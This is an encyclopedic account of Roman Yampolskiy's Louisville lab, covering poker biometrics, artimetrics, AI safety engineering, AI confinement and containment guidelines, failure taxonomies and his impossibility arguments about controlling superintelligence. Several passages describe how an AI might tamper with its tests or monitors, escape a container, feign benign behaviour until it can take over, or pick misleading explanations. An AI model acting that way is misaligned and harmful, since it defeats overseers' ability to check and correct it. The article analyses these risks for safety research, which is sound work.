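# Roman Yampolskiy's Cyber Security Lab at the University of Louisville

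## The laboratory, its people and the turn to AI safety, 2008–2012

The Cyber Security Lab is a research group at the University of Louisville, in Kentucky, built around one professor, the computer scientist Roman V. Yampolskiy. He founded it in 2008, the year he finished his doctorate and joined the university. It is part of the department of Computer Engineering and Computer Science in the Speed School of Engineering. The lab first studied computer security, in particular ways of recognising people and programs by their behaviour. Around 2011 Yampolskiy turned to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The lab is now known mostly for his writing on these dangers, including papers on confining a dangerous AI and a long argument that nobody will be able to control a system much more intelligent than people.

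Yampolskiy appears to still direct the lab, though the evidence is thin. His University of Louisville faculty page, *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D*, lists him as "founding and current director", but the page is old, and the "newest book" on it dates from 2018. Some accounts describe his directorship in the past tense. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *Professor Roman V. Yampolskiy*, covers events as late as November 2025 and still lists him as founder and director. Betty Coffman, who wrote the university's articles about him in 2024 and 2025, calls him an associate professor of computer science and does not mention a lab. The lab probably survives more as an affiliation for his work than as a staffed unit.

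The university's cybersecurity teaching is separate from the lab. *University of Louisville*, an entry in CAE Community's directory of American colleges with recognised cyber defence programmes, lists a graduate certificate in the engineering school and an undergraduate information security track in the College of Business. The contacts for both are academics other than Yampolskiy.

### Recognising players by how they bet

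The lab's early method was behavioural biometrics, which identifies a person or program by how it acts, such as its style of play, instead of by a physical trait such as a fingerprint. Yampolskiy brought the method from the University at Buffalo, where he wrote a dissertation on intrusion detection under the biometrics researcher Venu Govindaraju. Online poker was a natural test case because a thief who takes over a player's account has the right password but probably does not bet like the owner.

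Yampolskiy set out the procedure in *Human Computer Interaction Based Intrusion Detection*, a 2007 conference paper. He studied Texas Hold'em, which has four rounds of betting, one after players receive their two private cards and one after each of three releases of shared cards. For each round, the software records how often a player folds, checks, calls, raises, check-raises, re-raises or goes all-in. His sample profile covers 224 hands by a player named Bob, who folded 67 per cent of them before any shared card appeared and raised on only 4 per cent. Yampolskiy counts 24 numbers in such a profile, although seven actions over four rounds make 28.

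The program then builds a second profile from recent play and measures the Euclidean distance between the two. It subtracts each number from its counterpart, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. If the distance passes a threshold, which Yampolskiy set at 75, the system alerts an administrator that someone else may be playing. With 28 percentages in the profile, that threshold allows a typical drift of about 14 percentage points in each.

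To test the method, he compared each of 30 stored profiles with two others, one from the same player and one from a player chosen at random. The program wrongly accepted 8 intruders and wrongly rejected 5 legitimate players, so it got 47 of 60 comparisons right, or 78.33 per cent, where guessing would get half. Yampolskiy gives the false accept rate as 13.33 per cent, but he divides by all 60 comparisons. The usual method divides by the 30 intruder comparisons alone, which gives about 27 per cent.

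That result was weak compared with other methods of the time. In the same paper he listed reported accuracies of 94.7 to 100 per cent for typing rhythm and 98.25 to 100 per cent for mouse movements. He explained that there are only so many ways to play poker and that people change their play as they learn, so a profile might help to confirm a claimed identity but could not identify one person among many. Part of the weakness came from using Euclidean distance, which treats every number in the profile the same way. In *Similarity Measure Functions for Strategy-Based Biometrics* (2008), a measure based on expert knowledge of the game performed better than Euclidean distance and other standard measures.

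The method's advantage was convenience. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju point out in *Game Playing Tactic as a Behavioral Biometric for Human Identification* that it requires no special hardware, lets a casino check a player continuously, and identifies the person rather than the computer. They also wanted to use it to catch players who let a program play for them.

### From poker bots to artificial minds

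Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2007), in *Behavioral biometrics for recognition and verification of game bots*, applied the profiling method to the playing styles of poker bots and reported that it could both verify a bot's identity and recognise which bot was playing. They expected that as software came closer to people in ability, people would need to authenticate it much as they authenticate each other. In 2008 they named this line of work "artimetrics", from "artilect", the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's word for an artificial intellect.

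*Artimetrics*, a 2012 paper by Yampolskiy and Marina Gavrilova of the University of Calgary, defines artimetrics as the field that "identifies, classifies, and authenticates robots, software, and virtual reality agents". Yampolskiy's group in Louisville tried out several parts of it. Because face recognition software is designed for human faces, the group built a version for avatars, the figures that represent users in virtual worlds such as Second Life, and used the avatars' unusual colours as a clue. The group also tested software designed to identify human authors on text from chatbots. The software often recognised the chatbot, but had more trouble with chatbots that changed over time. Yampolskiy told Live Science, in *Virtual Sleuths to Unmask Online Villains*, that the avatar tools were all experimental.

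Tony Mansfield, a biometrics specialist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, doubted that anyone needed artimetrics. He argued that whoever runs a virtual world can give each avatar or robot a unique identifier, which should be as easy to read as a barcode. His objection holds wherever an authority issues the identifiers and can prevent forgery. Yampolskiy and Gavrilova were concerned with open systems that nobody controls, so the value of artimetrics depends on how common those systems become.

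Yampolskiy traces his interest in AI safety to the poker work. In *Q&A*, a 2024 interview with UofL News, he recalls writing algorithms to keep bots out of online casinos and then realising that the bots would only get better. His publications fit that account reasonably well. By 2012 he was proposing artimetrics as training for the experts who would one day examine dangerous AI systems. He argued that malware already contained some of the most powerful AI of the day and that methods for unmasking it could develop along with it.

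Yampolskiy's later work uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence throughout. AGI usually means AI that can perform most cognitive tasks about as well as a human, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Yampolskiy does not always distinguish between them. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), he argues that humans are not general intelligences because there are things no human could learn, such as estimating a person's face from a recording of their speech, which software can already do. By his definition, a general system could learn anything learnable, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He concludes that the debate about how quickly one would turn into the other is over "from definitions". However, his argument settles only how the words are used. A machine that matched people at most tasks and exceeded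 them at few would still be AGI in the ordinary sense, and how fast it might improve would remain an open factual question.

### The case against machine ethics

Yampolskiy's *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach* began as a talk in Thessaloniki in 2011 and was published the next year as an eight-page paper in a Springer volume. Machine ethics is the project of building moral rules or moral reasoning into machines. In the abstract, Yampolskiy calls attempts to let machines make ethical decisions, or to give them rights, "misguided", and challenges researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe even as they improve themselves. In 2012 he wrote a longer version, which gives the full argument, with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research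 Institute (MIRI).

Yampolskiy and Fox begin *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* by criticizing the machine ethics literature. They write that machine ethicists mostly argue over which school of human ethics to install, such as Kantian or utilitarian, and have in mind machines of human ability or less. But a machine with roughly human ability could work on its own design, as its engineers had done, and would probably soon surpass the human level.

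Their case against rules follows from that. Moral norms differ between societies, so no single code would satisfy everyone. Any code will also have gaps. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, fail repeatedly in his stories. A machine that has its own aims and is cleverer than the people who wrote its rules can find ways around the rules, most easily in situations nobody foresaw. A test of moral knowledge would not help much either, because a machine might predict perfectly what people would call right and have no inclination to do it.

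Yampolskiy and Fox then consider reasons for optimism. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that robots need only be law-abiding, since trade and courts keep the peace among people with different goals. They reply that this works between parties of comparable strength, but a superintelligence could evade punishment and would need nothing that humans had to sell. It might show its good intentions by opening its source code to inspection, but if it became better at deceiving than people were at checking, false reassurance would do harm. They also argue that intelligence would not bring morality with it. An agent pursuing a goal has reason to protect that goal from change, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. And since almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, a machine indifferent to people would compete with them for what they need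 to live.

They propose replacing machine ethics with "AI safety engineering", which treats dangerous AI as an engineering and security problem. The task for AIs modelled on the brain is to keep human values from being corrupted, while for AIs designed from scratch it is to define goals that serve people and preserve them as the AI improves itself. They regard sealing the machine off from the world, a subject Yampolskiy took up separately in 2012, as a stopgap. The "grand challenge" is to build a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of redesign without human help, ideally with each generation producing a proof that the next is safe.

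Yampolskiy and Fox do not claim to know how. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this result, a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot certify in general that whatever it proves is true, because it would then have to prove falsehoods as well. An AI that wants to approve a successor reasoning by the same rules faces this problem, since it must trust proofs it has not yet seen. Bugs are another obstacle, because errors multiply with complexity and a single one could void the guarantee. The only counterargument Yampolskiy and Fox offer is that an AI with the right goals would itself work to keep them. In 2012 Yampolskiy was still asking for a proof of safety, but in later papers he argues that nobody can supply one.

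Yampolskiy and Fox consider AGI research unethical unless safety is carefully designed in advance. They want review boards like those that have overseen medical and social research since the 1970s. A board would decide whether a proposal was for narrow AI, such as mail sorting, or might lead to AGI, in which case the board could impose anything from supervision to a complete ban. They cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on limits to experiments with recombinant DNA and then largely kept to them. The analogy is weak because restraint in one country may hand the lead to another, and because Yampolskiy and Fox give the boards no test for identifying work that could lead to AGI, a judgement the whole scheme depends on.

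Their position on rights is more conditional than the 2011 abstract suggests. They argue that machines should have no rights unless they have the features that give humans moral standing, and that engineers should avoid building in those features. Machines should not be able to suffer or wish for freedom, and preferably should not even look human. One reason is political, since software can easily copy itself and a system of equal rights would break down if one party could multiply at will.

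Machine ethicists can answer the title of Yampolskiy's 2011 paper better than they can answer its argument. The editors of a journal issue called *Machine Ethics*, who were not replying to him, hold that near-future systems are moral agents whether anyone likes it or not, because a driverless car or a diagnostic program has to make choices with ethical consequences. They also count machines designed to avoid unethical outcomes as "implicit" ethical agents, a category that includes much of what Yampolskiy calls safety engineering. Conversely, Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that some problems in machine ethics are ordinary design problems. Even people who shared Yampolskiy's worry about superintelligence kept the older name, machine ethics. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended developing a machine ethics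 that could cope with self-improving AI.

Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal has a further difficulty. They want a goal system that covers the whole range of human values at once, so somebody would have to work out what those values are, which is very close to the question they blame machine ethicists for debating. A narrower claim survives, which none of the replies addresses: rules imposed from outside will not control a system that has other goals and is more capable than the people who wrote the rules. Yampolskiy and Fox themselves allow that humanlike morality backed by law may be enough for machines near the human level.

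### Did the paper coin "AI safety"?

The university's UofL News article *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) says Yampolskiy "literally coined the term" AI safety. The 2024 interview and the Lifeboat Foundation's biography both trace the term to the 2011 paper.

His claim at the time was smaller. In the expanded version, he and Fox introduce "AI Safety Engineering" as a new term, but in the next paragraph they refer to "AI safety research" as already under way, with common themes, and cite work on it going back to 1998. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, a companion paper in the same Springer volume, Yampolskiy (2012) reviewed existing ideas from philosophers, economists and roboticists about handling superintelligence. The longer phrase got some use elsewhere, as when MIRI (2014) warned that "AI safety engineering" would become much harder if AI methods grew more opaque.

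Yampolskiy has a fair claim to having coined "AI safety engineering" and to being among the first computer scientists to work on the subject under that name. The claim that he coined "AI safety" is much weaker. Both words are common, and neither the university nor the foundation offers evidence that nobody had combined them before 2011.

### Students, co-authors and money

The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database, lists four people who earned doctorates under Yampolskiy at Louisville: Abdallah Mohamed in 2013, Nawaf Ali and Darryl D'Souza in 2014, and Marc Beck in 2015. The project invites additions, so later students may be missing. It does not give the subjects of the four dissertations, and it is unclear whether any of them were on AI safety. Ali did work on artimetrics, co-authoring the 2011 study that ran authorship software on chatbots. Yampolskiy also had master's students,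 one of whom won a departmental award in 2012, according to his profile on bepress, an academic publishing platform. The profile also lists many teaching awards of his own.

Yampolskiy did most of the safety writing alone. In the University of Louisville's *Selected Publications*, a list that runs to 2014, he is the sole author of all four papers on the dangers of advanced AI. The papers with co-authors cover other subjects, such as hiding messages in images, optimisation algorithms and avatar recognition. His co-authors on safety were not his doctoral graduates. Fox belonged to the Singularity Institute, and none of the co-authors on the later confinement papers, who include James Babcock, János Kramár and Michaël Trazzi, is among the four names in the genealogy database. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) lists "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft as Yampolskiy's co-author,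 but no such person exists, and the name is evidently a joke about the software that corrected his spelling.

Yampolskiy told the university's interviewer that when he started there was "no funding, no journals and no conferences on this stuff". Money came later, from people and organisations already worried about AI. In *Human ≠ AGI* he thanks Elon Musk, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Effective Altruism Ventures for "partially funding his work on AI Safety". He gives no amounts.

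## Confining an AI and classifying its failures, 2012–2019

### The confinement problem

Yampolskiy and Fox had described sealing a dangerous machine off from the world as a stopgap. Yampolskiy examined that stopgap in more detail in *Leakproofing the singularity*, which the Journal of Consciousness Studies published in 2012. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who two years earlier had written about the "singularity", a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of AI designs a more intelligent one. Chalmers suggested developing the first such systems in a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, and studying them there before deciding whether to give them access to the real one. He conceded that a perfectly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless, because people learn nothing from an AI they cannot observe, and observing it lets out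 information that can affect what they do.

Computer security already had a version of this problem, which Lampson (1973) named the confinement problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. When a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data, the program may do its job properly and also pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would probably never find out. Total isolation would prevent this, but Lampson thought it impractical because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. The alternative is to find and block every channel through which data might leave. A customer who can tolerate some leakage has the easier option of limiting how much information those channels can carry.

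Yampolskiy defined the equivalent problem for AI, reviewed existing solutions and proposed a protocol. It ranks levels of communication by how much information passes between the AI and its keepers, and includes the idea of "safe questions" that people could ask the AI. The reasoning resembles Lampson's less demanding option. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so ten such answers can express only 1,024 different messages. This leaves the AI little room to manipulate anybody, but it also removes much of the AI's benefit, because such short answers could hardly explain a new drug.

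Lampson's method only partly applies to AI. He required a confined program to keep nothing in memory between uses, but an AI that learns has to remember. He also doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system, so he worked from a list of the ones he could think of. That is reasonable when the program's author is about as clever as the defender, but a superintelligence might think of others. Lampson's program also needs an accomplice outside to receive the data, whereas an AI could try to influence whoever reads its answers. Yampolskiy accordingly claimed only that his protocol "might delay" the harm from a singularity while people benefited from the superintelligence.

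In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers called Yampolskiy's contribution "excellent" and was especially interested in the link to Lampson. He disagreed on one point, Yampolskiy's view that people should never release the AI, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers was not sure about this because somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

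In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) warned that an AI might pretend to be benign for years and pass every relevant test while it waited to take over. If that is right, passing tests is a poor reason to release an AI. Chalmers's other premise still holds, however. One laboratory that keeps its AI confined forever does nothing to stop another from releasing a worse one, so a rule against release works only if everyone follows it.

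### A container for testing

Yampolskiy returned to confinement with James Babcock of Cornell University and János Kramár of the University of Montreal, and the three called it containment. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) expanded a conference paper on the AGI containment problem that they had written the year before.

They wanted a container to stop the AI from affecting the outside world without permission and to keep test results trustworthy. They did not think disconnecting the computer from the internet was enough for the second purpose, because a disconnected AI could still falsify its test results, interfere with the systems monitoring it or alter the hardware it runs on. A test that the AI can tamper with may be worse than no test, because it gives the testers false reassurance.

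Babcock and colleagues checked the major products for isolating software and found that researchers had discovered critical vulnerabilities in every one within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products would ever contain a machine smarter than people.

Babcock and colleagues nevertheless proposed light, medium and heavy levels of containment, with the level matched to the risk. Heavy containment would restrict communication so tightly that the AI could not send a message complex enough to manipulate anyone. Lighter measures were worth having partly because researchers who find a container tedious to set up or incompatible with their usual tools will eventually break part of it to get their work done. Less capable systems also need less protection, and people might work with them for a long time if AI improves gradually. The group recommended combining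 several dissimilar mechanisms, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole system, and adding tripwires, which shut the AI down if it appears to be behaving dangerously. They wanted this work to start early because secure software needs years of independent review.

Their paper outlines a research programme more than a design. They thought developers could assemble a prototype from existing tools, but left open how much an AI could safely communicate, which tripwires were feasible and how good an AGI would be at finding vulnerabilities.

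All three regarded containment as temporary. They described it as a tool for developing AGI with more robust safety properties, such as learning what people value or helping its makers correct its faults. An AGI with both properties would not need a container. Yampolskiy also had a more general reason, which he gave in the 2016 paper with his fictitious co-author, Spellchecker. The paper proposes a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system will eventually fail. This is tolerable in cybersecurity, where the goal is to reduce the number of successful attacks. AI safety would have to prevent all of them, since a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery.

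Yampolskiy bases the "theorem" on historical examples, including picked locks and prison escapes, and gives no proof. It would hold if the chance of a breach stayed the same every year. With a 1 per cent annual chance, a system has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and its chance of surviving longer keeps falling towards zero. But if the defenders started at 1 per cent and halved the risk every year, the total chance of a breach, over all time, would stay below 2 per cent. Whether failure is inevitable therefore depends on whether the defences improve faster than the thing they confine. Yampolskiy has good reason for pessimism, because he is thinking of an AI that improves itself. His attempt to prove that control is impossible came later.

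### Eight pathways to a dangerous AI

Confinement is a response to an AI that may already be dangerous. In 2015 Yampolskiy published a taxonomy of the ways an AI could become dangerous. He thought the usual film story, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels, was probably the least likely. The taxonomy sorts these ways by stage, before or after deployment, and by four causes. Three are external: someone's deliberate act, a mistake, or the system's surroundings. The fourth is the AI's modification of itself.

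| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds an autonomous weapon | Someone orders a safe system to do something illegal |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
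| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own while it is still growing | A superhuman system discards its built-in friendliness as a bias |

The cells differ greatly in plausibility, and Yampolskiy does not estimate probabilities for them. He does argue that the most dangerous AI, and the hardest to defend against, is one that somebody makes malevolent on purpose, because a malicious designer can also include every other kind of fault. He adds that such a designer would want the predicted dangers to appear, so this case is not answered by the reply critics of AI safety often give, that the dangers depend on how engineers build a system and may never appear.

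The second argument is sound but limited. The first shows only that the worst deliberate AI would be at least as bad as the worst accidental one. This does not mean that malice accounts for most of the risk, which also depends on how often people build such systems and how capable those people are. If the organisations with the strongest AI mostly want it to be safe, their mistakes could do more harm than a weaker group's malice. In addition, Yampolskiy's main examples of deliberately dangerous AI are military robots and cyber weapons, whose makers would not call them malevolent. He admits that distinguishing a malevolent AI from a merely more effective weapon is an unsolved problem.

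The categories overlap too. Yampolskiy lists the case of IBM's question-answering system Watson learning to swear among the independent causes, although he says it came from bad data. His scheme puts deliberately training an AI on unsafe data under "on purpose", so the same fault can belong in a different cell of the grid depending on who supplied the data and why. He acknowledges that most of the problems could appear in several cells, and says he put each one where it was most likely to occur.

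*The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of AI risks, used the grid as its initial framework for classifying how risks arise because it was highly cited, simple and comprehensive, with adequate definitions. The reviewers gave the example of a person using a language model to write fake news for political gain, which counts as a deliberate cause after deployment.

### The timeline of failures

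In the 2016 paper, Yampolskiy turned from possible failures to actual ones. He divided them into mistakes in the learning phase and mistakes in the performance phase. In the learning phase, a system may learn something that merely correlates with what its designers wanted. His example is an often-repeated story about an image classifier that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to distinguish the backgrounds of the photographs instead. Performance-phase mistakes happen when the system is doing its job, and he refers readers to the 2015 taxonomy and other work for their causes.

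The timeline includes only failures that come from the intelligence a system was meant to show, which excludes ordinary software faults and industrial accidents. It lists only the first occurrence of each kind of failure. It also leaves out hacking and other intentional causes, even though Yampolskiy considered deliberate harm the greatest danger.

Sixteen entries met these rules. The earliest is the General Problem Solver of 1959, which failed to solve real-world problems. The latest include a fatal self-driving car crash and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which became abusive on Twitter. Yampolskiy wrote that the timeline "has an exponential trend" and predicted that failures would become more frequent and severe in proportion to AI's capability.

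The list cannot support that claim. Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016, the two years before Yampolskiy published it, and none fall between 1983 and 2010. AI systems surely failed in new ways during those 27 years, but recent failures were probably easier to find, particularly since many of the sources are news sites and blogs. Yampolskiy does not fit a curve to the data, and he concedes that with looser criteria the list "could be grown almost infinitely".

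He also applied the rules loosely. One entry for 2015 is a factory robot that grabbed and killed a worker. Yampolskiy notes that deadly accidents with industrial robots date from the technology's early days, and excludes them because they did not result from the machine's intelligence. The 2015 death should have been either excluded for the same reason or replaced by an earlier case. Another entry is the single game that a champion-level Go program lost in 2016, which is a failure only if people expected it to win every time.

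Even a complete list of reported failures would not show whether AI was becoming less reliable. The number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails per use, and what share of the failures somebody notices and reports. If use doubled every year and the other two stayed constant, reports would grow exponentially even though AI was no less reliable. Reports could even grow while AI became safer. To separate these effects, a researcher would need a measure of use, such as miles driven or decisions made, and a consistent reporting rule. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that opened in 2020 and accepts reports from anyone, has the same problem if people read its yearly totals as a failure rate.

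Severity is even harder to judge from the timeline, which has no scale for it. The 1983 entry is a false warning of a nuclear attack, potentially far worse than any later entry.

Part of the prediction does not depend on the trend. If many more people use AI for more important work, total harm can rise even while each system improves, and the total may matter more to the public than the rate. Yampolskiy's link to capability lacks evidence. His other generalisation from the list, that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", is almost impossible to refute because "eventually" has no time limit. He did derive some specific forecasts from it, including that software for screening job applicants would be systematically biased. By 2019 he could cite an Amazon hiring system that discriminated against women.

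### Classifying a failure

In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), Peter Scott, of the US-based Next Wave Institute, and Yampolskiy developed a more detailed scheme and applied it to dozens of cases, nearly all from 2016 to 2019. They hoped that consistent classification would help people choose a response after a failure and assess risks during development.

Their scheme has four dimensions, and the table shows how they used it to classify the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber car in 2018. The car's software had treated the pedestrian as a false alarm because reacting to too many real false alarms had made the ride jerky.

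| Dimension | Options | Uber death |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, for individuals, corporations or communities | Physical, for an individual |
| Agency | Accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious | Negligent |
| Preventability | Trivial, with some difficulty, with great difficulty or unpreventable | With some difficulty |
| Stage of introduction | Concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning | Testing |

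In this scheme, a failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have. It is intentional if a person causes it deliberately without meaning harm. The Uber case fits "negligent" fairly well, since anyone who makes a car less responsive to possible obstacles can foresee that it may ignore a real one. Under the 2015 grid, the death would simply be a mistake, whether or not the engineers should have known better.

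Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that ratings of agency and preventability are partly subjective. They did not test whether independent raters would agree, and some of their own ratings are hard to defend. For example, they classify Tay's racist messages as accidental, which they define as meaning that nobody could reasonably have foreseen them. But in 2015, months before Microsoft released Tay, Yampolskiy had written that any AI learning from bad examples could become socially inappropriate, "like a human raised by wolves". The failure was therefore foreseeable, which makes it negligence rather than an accident. The distinction matters in practice because it is much easier to hold a company responsible for a failure it could have foreseen.

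The definition of failure also shifts. Scott and Yampolskiy begin with the engineering definition that a system fails when it does not perform its expected function. Later they include Chinese software that removes mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre from social media, because many Western observers would consider the effect harmful, though they note that the software does exactly what its makers intended. A catalogue of harms could reasonably include it, but a rise in entries would then be even weaker evidence of whether AI systems are becoming less reliable. Scott and Yampolskiy also intended the scheme to guide responses to failures, but they recommend no particular response for any category.

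## The argument that advanced AI cannot be predicted, explained or controlled, 2016–2024

Yampolskiy had treated confinement as a temporary measure. From 2016 he asked whether people could control a superintelligence by any means. He looked for impossibility results, which are proofs that no method can achieve a stated goal under stated assumptions. The best known in computing is Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine whether every other program will stop or run forever. Yampolskiy thought researchers should find out whether AI control was possible before spending heavily on solutions. In a series of papers he argued that people cannot fully verify an advanced AI, predict its actions or understand its reasons, and in 2020 he concluded that they cannot control it.

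### Limits on verification

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Yampolskiy defines a verifier as an agent, such as a mathematician, a whole profession or a program, that checks a proof step by step. He argues that a proof deserves only as much trust as its verifier, and that every verifier can make mistakes, so something else must check the verifier, and so on without end. A verifier that checks itself does not solve the problem, because the error that makes it unreliable could also make it report that it is reliable. He concludes that nobody can be completely certain a proof is correct. Checking a program is mathematically a form of checking a proof, so the same applies to software, including AI.

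The conclusion is correct but modest, since it applies to every theorem in mathematics. If three verifiers each independently miss one error in a hundred, all three will miss the same error about one time in a million. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that probabilistic methods should give people "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". In his acknowledgements, he says that his argument is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is".

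AI is harder to check than a proof because it keeps learning and meets situations its designers did not foresee. Yampolskiy suggests that capability and control trade off like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, where more precision about one means less about the other. This is only an analogy, since he has no theory from which to derive the trade-off, as physicists do for position and momentum.

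*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states the problem of an endless chain of verifiers as a theorem. If people use one AGI to supervise another, the supervisor is as hard to verify as the system it supervises, so each added supervisor leaves another system to verify. If the supervisor is weaker than the system, there is some change the system could make to itself that would break the rules in a way the supervisor could not detect. This is a serious difficulty for plans to have people or weaker AIs oversee stronger ones, but the theorem shows only that such a change exists, not that a particular system would find it or have any reason to make it.

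### Predicting moves and predicting results

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter system, even when they know its goals. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

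The proof does not rule out predicting a system's goal or the result of its actions. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew that it would try to win, but not which move it would make on each turn. If they had known its moves, they could have played as well as it did. Someone watching a strong chess program play a beginner can likewise be almost certain of the result while being unsure of most of the moves.

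People can also predict some of the moves. An amateur can often tell that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and the proof does not rule out predicting most of an AI's decisions or knowing that it will never make certain ones. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than random and reviews what other writers think will remain predictable. For example, the laws of physics exclude some outcomes, and an AI's values, which its designers may be able to influence, indicate what it will try to bring about. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such proofs, asks how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

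Predicting that an AI will reach its goal is less reassuring outside chess. Chess moves have no side effects, so a programmer who wants a program to win need not care how it wins. In the real world, as Yampolskiy points out, most ways to reach a goal are undesirable or unsafe, and people often cannot state the goal precisely. An AI that is certain to find a cure for a disease could still harm patients by experimenting on them. Safety requires being able to rule out the dangerous methods, which is easier than predicting every step but harder than predicting success.

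### Explaining decisions

Yampolskiy made two linked claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Unexplainability is the claim that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and understandable. Incomprehensibility is the claim that people cannot fully understand some of the explanations an advanced AI could give.

To illustrate unexplainability, Yampolskiy describes a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. If the bank tells a rejected applicant only the two facts that counted most, it leaves out 98 others that also contributed. If it provides all hundred facts and the network's weights, the explanation is accurate but useless to the applicant.

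He generalises this with a result about data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, which makes it a form of lossless compression. But no method can losslessly shorten every message, because there are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings. He concludes that some decisions have no shorter explanation. An AI could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but it would miss some better ones.

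The counting argument proves that incompressible strings exist, but not that an AI's decisions are among them. Yampolskiy also assumes that an accurate explanation must be complete. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had earned $5,000 more. That explanation is accurate and easy to understand, even if the decision depended on a hundred facts. It would satisfy many applicants, but not an engineer who needs to know everything the network that made the decision might do.

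The argument for incomprehensibility starts from the premise that an ideal explanation of an AI's decision is a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. Since some proofs are too long or complex for anyone to follow, some explanations will be too. Yampolskiy also argues from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation.

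This last step mixes up the cause of a decision with a proof that it was right. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because that move scored highest in its search, whether or not the sacrifice is sound. A record of the search explains the move without proving that it was good, and any computer's decision could have such a record. Brcic and Yampolskiy rate both claims as unproven because both depend on treating an explanation as a proof. The worry about length remains, since the record could be far too long to read.

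They also raise a more practical concern and sketch a proof of it. Several simplified explanations will usually fit the same decision, so a dishonest system can choose one that makes a harmful decision look harmless. A person who sees only the explanation cannot tell, and the better the system understands that person, the more it can hide from them.

Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives people another way to check an AI system. In 2019 Yampolskiy wrote that an exact report of a network's workings "elucidates nothing", partly because the network represents data so abstractly. Researchers have since weakened that premise by finding features inside language models that people can recognise, such as patterns of activity for a particular place or topic.

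When people can read parts of a network in this way, they can rely less on the system's account of itself. But a decision can involve many features, and people can know what each one represents without knowing how they combine or what the network will do in an untested situation.

### Four types of control

Yampolskiy brought these claims together in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and published a journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2022. After collecting dozens of definitions by other writers, he defines the AI control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". A solution has to provide both control and safety. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he explained that control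 means humanity, perhaps as a whole, can undo any change, and safety means people face no existential danger, torture or similar harm.

Yampolskiy considers only what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that anyone who could control such a system could also control simpler ones, and he expects technology to reach that point eventually. But an impossibility proof for the worst case does not carry over to easier cases the way a solution would. He calls a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe fully controllable, and leaves the cases in between for future work.

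He then distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to the order "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and pulls in at the first rest stop |
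| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

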